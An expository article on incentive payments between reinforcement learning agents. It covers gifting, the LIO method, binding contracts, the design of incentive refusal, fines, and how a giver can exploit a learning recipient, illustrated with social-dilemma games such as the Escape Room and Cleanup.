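# Refusing Incentives in Multi-Agent Learning and What It Does to Cooperation

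## How learning agents pay each other to cooperate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, computer programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives its own numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Agents that pursue only their own reward often end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to solve this problem by letting agents reward one another. An *incentive* is a reward that one agent, the *giver*, gives another, the *recipient*, to influence what the recipient does.

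Such payments can lead selfish agents to cooperate. They can also draw a recipient into work that leaves it worse off, so some designs include *refusal*, which lets the recipient choose to stop an incentive, or an offer of one, from affecting it. How refusal affects cooperation depends on how the agents learn and how the payment works.

### Rewards, policies and gradients

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1.

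Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two broad ways to search. An agent can estimate how much each action is worth and take the best one, or it can adjust the policy directly. Most of the work on incentives relies on the direct approach, and in particular on *policy gradients*. The policy has parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and after an episode the agent changes them as follows:

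θ′ = θ + β · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, π(aₜ) is the probability the policy gave it, Gₜ is the return from that step onward, and β is the learning rate. The term ∇ log π(aₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes the action more probable. Actions that lead to high returns become more probable, and the others become less probable. Rewards enter this formula only through Gₜ, so anyone who can add to an agent's reward can influence what it learns.

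A *Markov game* extends the setting to several agents. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a separate reward function for each agent, a discount factor, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and everyone's actions. Learning is much harder with several agents because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others change their policies.

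### Social dilemmas and equilibria

A *social dilemma* is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all would do better if all cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with agent A's listed first, recur throughout the research on incentives.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
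| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting (0 instead of −1 if B cooperates, −2 instead of −3 if B defects). The same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation is the *efficient outcome* of this game, the one that maximises the sum of all agents' payoffs.

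The structure depends only on the order of the payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, state the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. T > R represents greed and P > S represents fear.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the table. A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose an agent can do a job at a cost of 1, and the job is worth 10 to another agent. The first agent threatens to refuse any payment below 5. If the other agent believes the threat, it does best to pay 5, and neither can gain by changing its policy alone. But the threat is empty,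 because the first agent would do better to accept an offer of 2 than to refuse it. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring that no agent could gain by changing its own policy from any state of the game, including states that play never reaches.

### Three ways to pay

The simplest way for one agent to reward another is a *gift*, which it chooses like any other action. Lupu and Precup (2020) introduced this design in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents can move, gather apples or give some reward, and must learn when giving is worthwhile. In the zero-sum version, a gift of value g immediately reduces the giver's reward by g.

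A *learned incentive function* is a component of an agent, separate from its policy, that sets a reward for each of the other agents based on what they have just done. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Their method is called LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Others.

A *binding offer* is a promise, made before play and enforced afterwards, to pay a stated amount if the recipient takes stated actions. Game theorists have long analysed such promises. Learning researchers study a close relative, the *contract*, which is a set of reward transfers, conditional on states and actions, that takes effect once the required agents accept it. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example for the prisoner's dilemma above, in which anyone who defects owes the other agent 1.5. A lone defector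 and the cooperator it defected against then both end up with −1.5, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

That contract works because, unlike a gift, it commits both agents before they act. They know in advance that the transfer will happen, and neither can back out of it later.

### What gifts cannot change

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved how little a gift can do to the equilibria of a game that agents play once. They add to each agent's choice of action a second choice, the size of its gift. With two agents, the payoff becomes:

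payoff with gifts = payoff from the original game − own gift + the other agent's gift

With more agents, each gift splits equally among the others. Whatever the other agents do, an agent that attaches a gift of size g to an action ends up with exactly g less than if it had taken the same action without the gift. Giving is therefore *strictly dominated*, meaning that some alternative is better in every case, so no agent gives anything in equilibrium. The game with gifts has the same equilibria as the original game, with every gift set to zero. In a prisoner's dilemma between two selfish agents, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium when they can make gifts.

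Later authors sometimes cite the theorem without mentioning its limits. It applies only to games played once. In a repeated game, as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's policy can depend on whether it received a gift earlier, and new equilibria may appear. The theorem also does not describe how agents reach an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, gifts made early in training can influence which one the agents reach.

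Gifts can help learning agents cooperate in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two agents earn 2 each if they hunt together, a safe 1 if they forage, and a loss if they hunt alone. When the loss was 6, learners reached the better equilibrium, where both hunt, in 8.6% of 1,024 runs without gifts and 21.4% with them. When the loss was 10, gifts raised the share from 0% to 19.0%. When the loss was only 2, gifts slightly lowered it, from 25.4% to 22.0%. Gifts don't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has no better equilibrium to reach.

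Lupu and Precup saw much the same pattern in a larger environment, where ten agents gathered apples that regrow more slowly when fewer apples remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. The agents went through a long phase of overharvesting without gifts, but avoided nearly all of it when they could make zero-sum gifts. Part of the benefit was an accident of the design. Random exploration forced agents to make costly gifts to whoever stood in front of them, so they learned early to fire a beam that temporarily removed others from the game, which also relieved the pressure on the apples. Although gifts had changed the course of learning, the rate of giving had fallen towards zero by the end of training.

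### Why an ordinary payment action learns poorly

A second obstacle to gifts lies in the learning algorithm. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a small game they designed, the Escape Room. Each agent starts at the same kind of point and can move to a lever or to a door. The door opens only if enough agents are at the lever. An agent that goes through the open door gets a reward of +10 and ends the episode. Pulling the lever gives a reward of -1, as does any move made while too few agents are at the lever. Episodes last at most five steps.

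The best joint result is 10 − 1 = 9 with two agents and one required puller, and 10 − 2 = 8 with three agents and two required pullers. In both cases, some agent has to take a loss for another to win, and none does so voluntarily.

The obvious solution is for the agent at the door to reward the agent at the lever, but a standard learner has no means of tracing the later benefit back to the rewards it gave. Suppose the agent at the door can send the other agent a reward of 2, which more than offsets the penalty for pulling the lever. A standard learner judges this action by the return that follows within the same episode, and in that episode giving the reward only lowers its own return. The recipient changes its behaviour only after it has updated its policy, usually many times over many episodes.

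Yang and colleagues trained policy gradient agents that could pay each other a fixed amount in one version and an amount of their choice in another. Only some runs solved the Escape Room, and results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents that could not pay each other never found the cooperative solution. They stayed at the start or headed for the closed door.

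### How LIO works

LIO handles the delay by including the recipient's learning in the giver's calculation. Each LIO agent has a policy with parameters θ and a separate incentive function with parameters η. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's own observation and the actions of all other agents, and outputs a reward for each of them between zero and a fixed maximum. The maximum was 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the other games, enough to outweigh the reward a recipient gives up by cooperating. An agent cannot reward itself. In a group of LIO agents, every agent is both a giver and a recipient.

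Training repeats the same cycle. The agents play an episode, and at every step the total reward of recipient j is:

total reward of j = environment reward of j + Σᵢ (incentive from agent i to j)

The recipient then updates its policy with the policy gradient formula given earlier, computing the returns Gₜ from this total reward. It treats a unit of incentive like a unit of reward from the environment. The updated parameters θ′ⱼ therefore depend on the incentives it received, which in turn depend on the givers' parameters η.

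Next, all agents play a new episode with their updated policies. The giver needs this new trajectory because an incentive has no measurable effect until the recipient has learned from it. A variant that reused the first episode for both purposes performed worse and gave out more reward than necessary.

The giver now adjusts its incentive function to maximise:

Jᵢ = (expected environment return of i in the new episode) − α · (discounted sum of incentives that i paid in the first episode)

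Incentives that the giver itself received play no part in this objective, since its policy has already responded to them. To find out how to change η, the giver applies the chain rule to the first term:

∂(return of i)/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) · (∂(return of i)/∂θ′ⱼ)

The factor ∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ is the effect of the giver's payments on the recipient's learning step. The giver can compute it because the update rule is known and the incentives enter it through the returns, so a slightly higher payment for an action moves the recipient's policy slightly more towards that action. The factor ∂(return of i)/∂θ′ⱼ is the effect of the recipient's new behaviour on the giver's own return, which the giver estimates from the fresh episode. The giver multiplies the two factors and sums over all recipients to find the direction in which to change its incentive function.

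A LIO agent pays others only because it estimates how its payments will alter what they do next. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the other agents' behaviour is fixed, in which case every payment is a waste. Nothing in LIO commits an agent to keep paying.

In its basic form, LIO also requires the giver to know the recipient's parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues built a decentralised version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour and simulates their updates. The giver must still know what the others observe and what rewards they receive.

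The cost term, weighted by α in the objective, determines how far these agents are really paying for cooperation. It applies only to the incentive function, on the reasoning that the policy does not decide on payments and should not be penalized for them. α was also hard to set. If it is too large, the penalty drives all incentives to zero before either side has learned what incentives can do. If it is zero, agents may hand out rewards that serve no purpose. In Cleanup, the largest of the games, α was 0.0001, so a payment of 1 counted as only 0.0001 against the giver. In the prisoner's dilemma it was zero. In the Escape Room the cost had full weight, though with a separate and slower learning rate.

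### What LIO achieved in 2020

The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for an exact analysis. Let the giver pay c when the other agent cooperates and d when it defects. The recipient's probability of cooperating then moves in proportion to

c − d − 1

where the 1 is what the recipient would gain by defecting. For the giver, the other agent's cooperation is always worth 2: it gets −1 instead of −3 if it cooperates itself, and 0 instead of −2 if it defects. Each update therefore raises c and lowers d. Sooner or later the difference exceeds 1, and from then on the recipient becomes steadily more cooperative. With both agents doing this to each other, Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

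Both the proof and the experiment leave out the cost of giving. An agent could in principle still come out ahead, since it would spend a little over 1 to gain 2, but neither tested this. In 20 runs with estimated gradients, pairs of LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2, the efficient outcome. Both agents could pay in these runs. When LIO was paired with a learner that could not pay, the result was lopsided, which is relevant to exploitation.

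The Escape Room results, also from 20 runs for each group size, are stronger evidence because giving incentives carried a real penalty there. Two LIO agents approached the maximum collective return of 9, and three approached the maximum of 8. One agent went to the door while the rest pulled the lever. The agents at the lever had received incentives for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. The agent at the door eventually received almost nothing from the others, who had learned that rewarding it brought them no benefit. The decentralised version also solved both games, but more slowly.

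Cleanup is a harder test and closer to a real shared-resource problem. Two agents share a small grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. An agent earns +1 for each apple it collects. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and above a certain level of waste they do not grow at all. Every episode begins above that level, with no apples. An agent can clear waste by firing a cleaning beam, but only from the river side, away from the apples, and it earns nothing for doing so. Each agent therefore has an incentive to wait in the orchard while the other cleans.

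Over five runs on each of two map sizes, LIO agents collected considerably more reward than ordinary learners or agents designed to be averse to unequal rewards. They came close to a single central controller trained to maximise the joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other gathered almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary learners also discovered cleaning, but then both competed for the apples.

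To test which actions the harvesting agent rewarded, the researchers periodically paired it with three scripted partners: one that wandered in the river, one that cleaned, and one that fired the beam and missed. At several points up to 35,000 episodes into training, the harvester gave clearly more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. According to the researchers, it had probably forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed. At one stage in training, a competent cleaner also stopped cleaning for a while, and the researchers note that an agent may change its behaviour when it is rewarded for the wrong actions.

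These results date from 2020 and come from small environments, and five runs are weak evidence for the Cleanup findings. Altmann and colleagues later found that LIO cooperates well under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table above but less well when all the payoffs are rescaled, even though the dilemma stays the same. They attribute this to incentives whose size depends on the absolute scale of the rewards. In the original set-up, an incentive must exceed 1 to make cooperation worthwhile, and the cap is 3. If every payoff is multiplied by four, the incentive must exceed 4, which the cap does not allow. However, LIO withstood every change of scale they tried in a four-agent coin-collecting game. Their own method, in which agents exchange the differences between their rewards, maintained cooperation without retuning, provided that the agents report those differences honestly.

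In LIO, every incentive an agent receives is added to its total reward, and the agent cannot refuse it. The giver's gradient depends on this, because it is calculated on the assumption that whatever the giver gives will feed into the recipient's next update. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that how to keep an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others remained an open question. In discussing future work, they wrote that "LIO assumes that recipients cannot reject an incentive", and suggested that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it judges the other agents' behaviour.

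## What it means to refuse an incentive

Yang and colleagues did not specify how an agent might reject an incentive. Models of refusal differ in when the recipient chooses, how much a single refusal cancels and who ends up with the money. These differences can determine whether agents cooperate.

### Acceptance as a variable

Let pᵢⱼ be the payment that agent i makes to agent j at some step. Let zⱼᵢ be j's response, which is 1 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses. The recipient's reward is then:

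total reward of j = environment reward of j + Σᵢ zⱼᵢ · pᵢⱼ

LIO is the special case in which z is always 1. If the recipient turns down an offer before any payment is due, z is 0 for whatever the offer would have paid.

The economist Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, uses the same variable. In earlier work on game theory, Jackson and Wilkie had assumed that players always accept what others promise to pay them. Yamada thought this arbitrary, since a player can decline. He gave each player a function that outputs 1 or 0 for every other player's promise.

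Because z multiplies the payment in the formula, refusing has no effect when the payment is zero. If an agent learns to do costly work while another agent pays for it, and the payments then stop, the worker has nothing to refuse and can protect itself only by stopping the work.

### Lost and returned payments

The giver's cost depends on what happens to a refused payment:

cost to i if refused payments are lost = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

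cost to i if refused payments are returned = Σⱼ zⱼᵢ · pᵢⱼ

In Yamada's model, a refused payment stays with the giver. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chelărescu's 2021 master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, adds a reject-reward action to LIO but still charges the giver for rejected rewards. This follows naturally from LIO, whose cost term counts every incentive the giver sends.

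An accepted payment moves reward from one agent to another and leaves their total unchanged. A refused payment also leaves the total unchanged if it returns to the giver. If it is lost instead, the total falls, even if both agents behave exactly as they would have otherwise.

The two versions also affect a LIO giver's learning differently. A refused payment never enters the recipient's update, so the giver's gradient includes no benefit from paying more. If the payment is lost, only the cost term remains, and it pushes the giver to pay less. If the payment is returned, the cost disappears too, and the giver learns nothing from that step. In both cases, only payments that the recipient accepts can push the giver to offer more.

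### Choices in the design

A recipient can judge an offer only if it sees the offer before deciding whether to accept. Yamada analysed both cases. In one version, players announce their acceptances at the same time as the others announce their payments, so acceptance can depend only on the actions that everyone takes later. In another, acceptance depends on the promised payments, so a player can accept a large payment and refuse a small one. This second version fits LIO awkwardly, because agents in the Escape Room commit to their actions and disclose them before the incentive functions compute any payments. An agent that decides whether to refuse when it chooses its action therefore does not know how much it is refusing.

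A recipient that refuses an incentive before acting can also avoid the work, whereas one that refuses afterwards has already done it.

Yamada's players accept or refuse each giver's incentives separately. Chelărescu's reject-reward action discards the incentives from all givers at once, so an agent can't refuse a bad giver's incentives without also losing those from good ones. With only two agents, the two rules are equivalent.

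*Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2012) lists rejection among the optional features of binding offers. Rejection has the same effect as the giver withdrawing the offer, but the recipient makes the decision. The paper also studies conditional offers, in which one player promises a payment on condition that the other promises one in return. In *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (Goranko and Turrini, 2013), rejecting such an offer cancels both promises and leaves the current game as it was, so the recipient cannot keep the promise it likes and reject the other. Players may also be able to leave the negotiation, which ends it with the last version of the game that everyone had accepted.

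A refusal may cancel only the refuser's own part of an arrangement or veto it for everyone. In one of Yamada's models, promised payments can depend on the product of all the acceptance variables. This product is 1 only if every player accepts every payment, so players can make promises that lapse if anyone refuses any payment. Some contracts between learning agents give each agent a similar veto.

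### One job under different rules

In the earlier example, a job costs one agent 1 and is worth 10 to another. Suppose payments come in whole units and the recipient works only if it expects to gain. Without a payment, both agents get 0. The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Rule | What happens | Giver | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient sees a binding offer, then decides | The giver offers 2; the recipient accepts and works | 8 | 1 |
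| The recipient first commits to refuse anything below 9 | The giver offers 9; the recipient accepts and works | 1 | 8 |
| The recipient may refuse after working, and the payment is returned | The recipient works, then refuses 2 | 10 | −1 |
| The recipient may refuse after working, and the payment is lost | The recipient works, then refuses 2 | 8 | −1 |
| The giver pays in advance, and a refused payment is returned | The recipient refuses 2 and does not work | 0 | 0 |
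| The giver pays in advance, and a refused payment is lost | The recipient refuses 2 and does not work | −2 | 0 |

The first two rows show how refusal can work as a bargaining tool. A threat to refuse an offer of 2 is normally not credible, but if the recipient can bind itself in advance to refuse low offers, and the giver knows this, the recipient gets nearly all the gain. In both cases the agents do the same work and their total payoff is 9, but the division is reversed.

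The other rows show what a refusal would do, whether or not a selfish agent would choose it. Refusing after the work is done hurts only the recipient, because the giver already has its 10 and is even better off if its payment is returned. Refusing before the work hurts the giver, because the recipient then does not do the job.

Learning agents add a complication because they try actions at random. Suppose the recipient refuses with probability q, regardless of whether it works. A payment of p for the job then gives it an expected gain of:

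(1 − q) · p − 1

The giver must therefore pay more than 1/(1 − q), which is 2 if the recipient refuses half the time. In the Escape Room, where the lever also costs 1, a LIO agent can pay at most 2. At that payment, the giver's expected cost per job is 2 if refused payments are lost and 1 if they are returned. Frequent random refusals can thus make the work unprofitable for the recipient before either agent has learned how refusal can be useful.

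### Taking a payment without being influenced by it

An agent can resist an incentive without refusing it. If the giver in the example pays 2 in advance, the recipient can keep the money and not work, which leaves the giver with −2 and the recipient with 2. Here z equals 1, and the payment has changed the recipient's reward but not its behaviour. Binding offers rule this out, because the payment is due only if the recipient does the work.

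An agent can also leave the incentives it receives out of its learning update. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with simulated robots that used LIO. One agent learned from its environment reward alone but continued to send incentives to the others. It consistently earned more than the other agents over ten runs each of the Escape Room and the prisoner's dilemma.

In the Escape Room, refusing incentives did not stop the group from cooperating. Two agents reached the best joint result after about 12,500 episodes, compared with 20,000 when both used ordinary LIO. In a group of four that needed two agents at the lever, the time fell from 14,000 to 10,500 episodes. Learning was probably faster because an agent that refuses incentives to pull the lever goes for the door, which settles the division of labour early. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has no such division of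 labour, the agent that refused incentives reached its own highest payoff. It can get that payoff only by defecting against a cooperator, so the pair fell short of the efficient outcome.

Ignoring every payment has the same effect on an agent's own learning as fixing z at 0. But refusal is a choice, so an agent can refuse at some times and not at others. An agent that ignores payments in its update can also keep them, which matters if they are worth something outside training. The Escape Room result suggests that cooperation can survive when one agent doesn't respond to payment, if the others still do. It does not show what happens when all agents can refuse and must learn when to.

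### Refusing a partner

Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma have long included a stronger kind of refusal, in which a player declines to play with another at all. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion let players choose and refuse partners based on the payoffs they expected. Mutual cooperation emerged faster than when everyone had to play everyone else.

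Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the mechanism in more detail with populations of 30 players. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its victim 0. In each of 150 rounds, a player proposed a game to the partner from whom it expected most. It refused proposals from anyone whose expected payoff was below a tolerance level of 1.6. After each encounter, it updated its expectation:

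new expectation = 0.7 · old expectation + 0.3 · latest payoff

All expectations started at 3. A player that cooperated while its partner defected got 0, and its expectation of that partner fell to 2.1, which was still tolerable. If this happened again in their next game, the expectation fell to 1.47 and the player refused that partner from then on. A player whose proposal was refused got 1, and one that neither made nor accepted any proposals got 1.6. After each tournament, the highest-scoring players produced the next generation.

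With random partners and no refusal, many of the 40 simulated populations never reached full cooperation. With choice and refusal, nearly all settled either on full cooperation or on a pattern where each pair defected about once and then cooperated.

The result depended on the payoff for a refused proposal. Raising it from 1 to 2.75 made being refused so attractive that some populations got stuck. Their members defected until no one would play with them, and cooperative newcomers died out. The same isolation appeared in some runs when players weighted recent payoffs so heavily that they refused a partner after a single betrayal. When the tolerance level itself could evolve, it rose to about 2.1 on average, making players stricter and bringing them close to the point at which one betrayal ends a relationship. Average payoffs were then generally lower than with the fixed, more lenient level.

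### Staying out of the game

Players can also refuse to join a group activity. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, model a large population in which random groups are invited to play a public goods game. Each cooperator puts 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and divided equally among all participants, including defectors, who contribute nothing. A third type, the loner, declines to play and receives a safe payoff σ, which is more than defectors earn when everyone in the group defects but less than cooperators earn when everyone cooperates.

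A contribution of 1 returns r/S to the player who made it, where S is the number of participants. With r = 3, the player gets back 0.6 in a group of five, which is a net loss, and 1.5 in a group of two, which is a net gain.

This produces a cycle. When most players cooperate, defecting has the highest payoff. When defectors become common, staying out has a higher payoff. Once most players stay out, the groups that form are small, and cooperators do better on average than defectors or loners. Cooperators then become more common until defecting is attractive again. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a summary of this research, notes that Semmann and colleagues confirmed the oscillations experimentally in 2003.

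In the standard version of the model, where players imitate those who earn more, the three types coexist in endless cycles if r is above 2. Voluntary participation keeps cooperation from dying out, but the average payoff over time is only σ, the same as if there were no game. It helps more when players interact only with their neighbours on a grid. With σ = 1, cooperators on the grid survive for every r above 2, whereas they need an r of about 3.9 if participation is compulsory. The average payoff still falls below σ at low values of r.

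These results don't carry over directly to refusing a payment. A player that refuses a partner takes away whatever the partner would have gained from playing, but an agent that refuses a payment and keeps working takes nothing from the giver. In the job example, the giver still ends up with 8 or 10. Partner refusal also works because players can find someone else to play with, and optional participation works because groups shrink when loners stay out. Neither can happen in a game between two fixed agents. A loner also has a guaranteed income, while an agent that refuses a payment is still affected by what the other agent does. These populations change through selection or imitation of successful players, whereas LIO agents update their own policies using gradients.

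### Fines

Incentives in LIO are never negative, and neither are the transfers in Yamada's model. If payments could be negative, an agent that wants as much reward as possible would accept every positive payment and refuse every fine. With one giver, its reward would be:

total reward = environment reward + max(0, p)

If players could refuse fines, fines would have no effect. This would be a serious loss, because punishment can strongly support cooperation. Hauert and colleagues cite earlier research in which players could fine particular members of their group after each round. Cooperation became firmly established, even when fining was costly to the punisher. Fining could not have worked this way if players had been free to decline the fines.

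Making fines impossible to refuse creates a different problem. In the job example, the giver could threaten to fine the other agent 2 for not working. The other agent would then work without pay, since losing 1 is better than losing 2. The giver would gain 10, and the other agent would be worse off than if the two had never interacted.

A way out is to let agents refuse a fine before play but not after they have incurred it. Whether this works depends on whom the refusal binds. Take the contract for the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, under which a defector owes the other agent 1.5. Suppose that each agent can exempt itself from the fine before play, while the other remains liable. If only A does so, A defects. B then gets −3 by cooperating and −3.5 by defecting, because it would have to pay the fine, so it cooperates. The choice of whether to accept the fine leads to these payoffs,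 with A's first:

| | B accepts the fine | B refuses the fine |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the fine | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A refuses the fine | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so both agents refuse the fine and then defect. If a refusal instead voids the whole contract, neither agent can escape its own fine while the other remains liable. Each agent ends up with −1 if both accept and −2 if either refuses, so both have reason to accept.

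Agents can also create a fine out of positive payments. *Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players* (2012) shows that offers of zero or more can simulate negative payments in a model where offers are binding and players cannot refuse them. One way is a deposit, where B promises to pay A 1.5 whatever happens, and A promises to pay B 1.5 if B cooperates. The two payments cancel if B cooperates, and B loses 1.5 if it defects. B can decline to promise the deposit, but once both promises are binding, the only payment it can refuse is its own refund.

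## When an incentive exploits its recipient

Incentives can leave a recipient worse off when the giver rewards it for work it would otherwise do at a loss, then cuts the reward once it does the work reliably. The recipient is slow to unlearn the work, so it continues at a loss. Chelărescu defines exploitation as an agent cooperating and ending up with less, incentives included, than if it had never cooperated.

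### Why the payment shrinks

No agent has to plan this. It can follow from the way LIO agents learn, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the recipient either works, at a cost of 1, or stays idle and gets nothing. It works with probability p, which depends on a single policy parameter x through the logistic function. If the payment for working is c, the average policy gradient update is:

change in x = β · p(1 − p) · (c − 1)

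The factor p(1 − p) is small when the recipient nearly always does the same thing, because the recipient rarely tries the alternative. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A recipient that works 99% of the time therefore adjusts x about 25 times more slowly than an undecided one, even if both lose the same amount by working.

The giver also has less reason to pay a recipient that already works reliably. If the work is worth V to the giver, a small increase in c brings it a benefit of roughly:

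β · V · [p(1 − p)]²

The factor appears twice because the payment must change x, and x must then change the probability of work. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this benefit shrinks more than 600-fold, while the cost of the same increase in payment, α · p, nearly doubles. A LIO agent that counts the cost of its payments will therefore tend to reduce them. If the recipient then becomes less likely to work, the benefit of paying grows and the payments may rise again, though not necessarily above 1.

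Yang and colleagues observed this in a one-sided version of the Escape Room. One agent could win 10 at the door, and the other could only pull the lever, for a reward of -1, or stay put, for a reward of 0. When both were plain policy gradient learners, the second agent stayed put and got 0. When the first was a LIO agent, the pair came close to the maximum combined return of 9, but the second agent averaged less than 0 even with incentives included. The researchers explain that the incentives did not have to stay above 1 throughout training, because the recipient had come to favour the lever early on and, as its exploration declined, might not go back to staying put. They mention this in an appendix and do not call it exploitation, but it fits Chelărescu's definition.

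### Cutting the payment on purpose

A giver that knows how its recipient learns can deliberately profit from the same pattern. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) studied a giver that pays for results over T rounds. The recipient is *mean-based*, meaning it rarely picks an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below that of the best action. They proved that if the giver pays a share of each result's value, one optimal strategy is to offer a fixed share for some of the rounds and nothing after that.

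In their example, success is worth 1 to the giver, and the recipient chooses among three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

With a constant payment, the giver can earn at most 1/3 per round. It can do so by paying slightly more than 2/3 for each success. The recipient then makes a full effort and earns about 1/6 per round.

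Suppose the giver stops paying halfway through. By then, partial and full effort would each have earned the recipient about T/12 in total, and no effort would have earned nothing. Without payment, the total for full effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for partial effort by only 1/6. The recipient switches to partial effort, since it has the highest total until the last round. By the end, the recipient has lost everything it gained in the first half, and the giver has earned an average of 5/12 per round instead of 1/3.

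The giver needs to know roughly when the interaction will end, and uncertainty about this reduces its advantage. The giver also gains nothing from changing the payment if the recipient uses a *no-swap-regret* algorithm, which means that, in the long run, the recipient could not have done noticeably better by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. The mean-based recipient doesn't meet this condition, because it would have been T/12 better off making no effort whenever it made a partial one. In some games, though, cutting the payment leaves both sides better off than the best constant payment would.

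The recipients in this theory are also guaranteed to do about as well over many rounds as if they had stuck to the best single action. Since making no effort always yields 0, they cannot end up far below 0 overall. LIO's recipients lack this protection because they are plain policy gradient learners, which have no such guarantee.

### A LIO agent against a plain learner

Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with a plain policy gradient learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The plain learner learned to cooperate, while the LIO agent defected. Their collective reward was close to −3, with 0 for the LIO agent and −3 for its partner.

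The reported result, which looks like exploitation, leaves out the payments. Each agent would get −2 if both defected, so a payment of more than 1 would leave the cooperator better off than mutual defection would. A payment of 1.5 would give both agents −1.5. Since giving cost nothing in this experiment, the giver had no reason to cut its payments, which at the cap of 3 would have brought the cooperator up to 0.

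The experiment shows that LIO can produce one-sided cooperation. The LIO agent could reward its partner for cooperating, but the partner could not reward it in return, so the LIO agent had no reason to stop defecting. The total of −3 is still better than the −4 from mutual defection.

### Measuring exploitation

Chelărescu turns his definition into a number:

exploitation of agent i = max(0, return of i under independent learning − return of i under incentives)

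The formula applies to each training episode. The second return includes payments, while the first return comes from a separate run in which all agents use *actor-critic* learning and exchange no incentives. Actor-critic learning is a form of policy gradient in which the agent also learns to estimate its expected return and uses the estimate to judge its actions.

The measure depends on how well the independent learners do. In the original two-player Escape Room, both end up going to the closed door, for a return of −1, because earlier in training they sometimes found it open when the other agent happened to be at the lever. Chelărescu also tried a version in which the reward for reaching the open door is only 1.1. That occasional reward is too small to attract them, so they learn to stay at the start for a return of 0. The table shows the measure's value for an agent that pulls the lever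 without receiving an incentive.

| Reward at the door | Independent learner | Unpaid worker | Measured exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The worker does the same unrewarded job in both games, and the other agent gains far more from it in the original. But the measure shows exploitation only in the modified game. Chelărescu recognised this problem and therefore used the modified game for his experiments. A better baseline would be the return an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. This is 0 in both games, because staying put carries no penalty, so the measured exploitation would be 1 in both.

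Chance alone can also produce measured exploitation, because the formula replaces every negative difference with zero. Suppose the two returns are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. Incentives then make no difference on average, but the average measured exploitation is 0.56. One remedy is to average the returns before comparing them. Altmann and colleagues do something similar in their method, where each agent compares a neighbour's reward with its own average over a training epoch, so a lasting disadvantage counts for more than a single bad outcome.

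A related problem is how to treat early gains. In the example from Guruganesh and colleagues, the recipient gains 1/6 per round in the first half and loses 1/6 per round in the second. Its total loss compared with making no effort is zero, but a measure applied to each round separately would give an average exploitation of 1/12. Which figure is more meaningful depends on whether the early rewards are worth anything to the agent. If training is only preparation for later use, the final rounds matter most.

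The independent runs also do not show what would happen if only one agent refused incentives while the others continued to exchange them. In larger groups, an agent can gain by staying out of an agreement that the others keep. A positive score does not mean that the agent received too little reward for its work. When Chelărescu trained LIO agents in Cleanup, the giver lost out by giving incentives that were too large.

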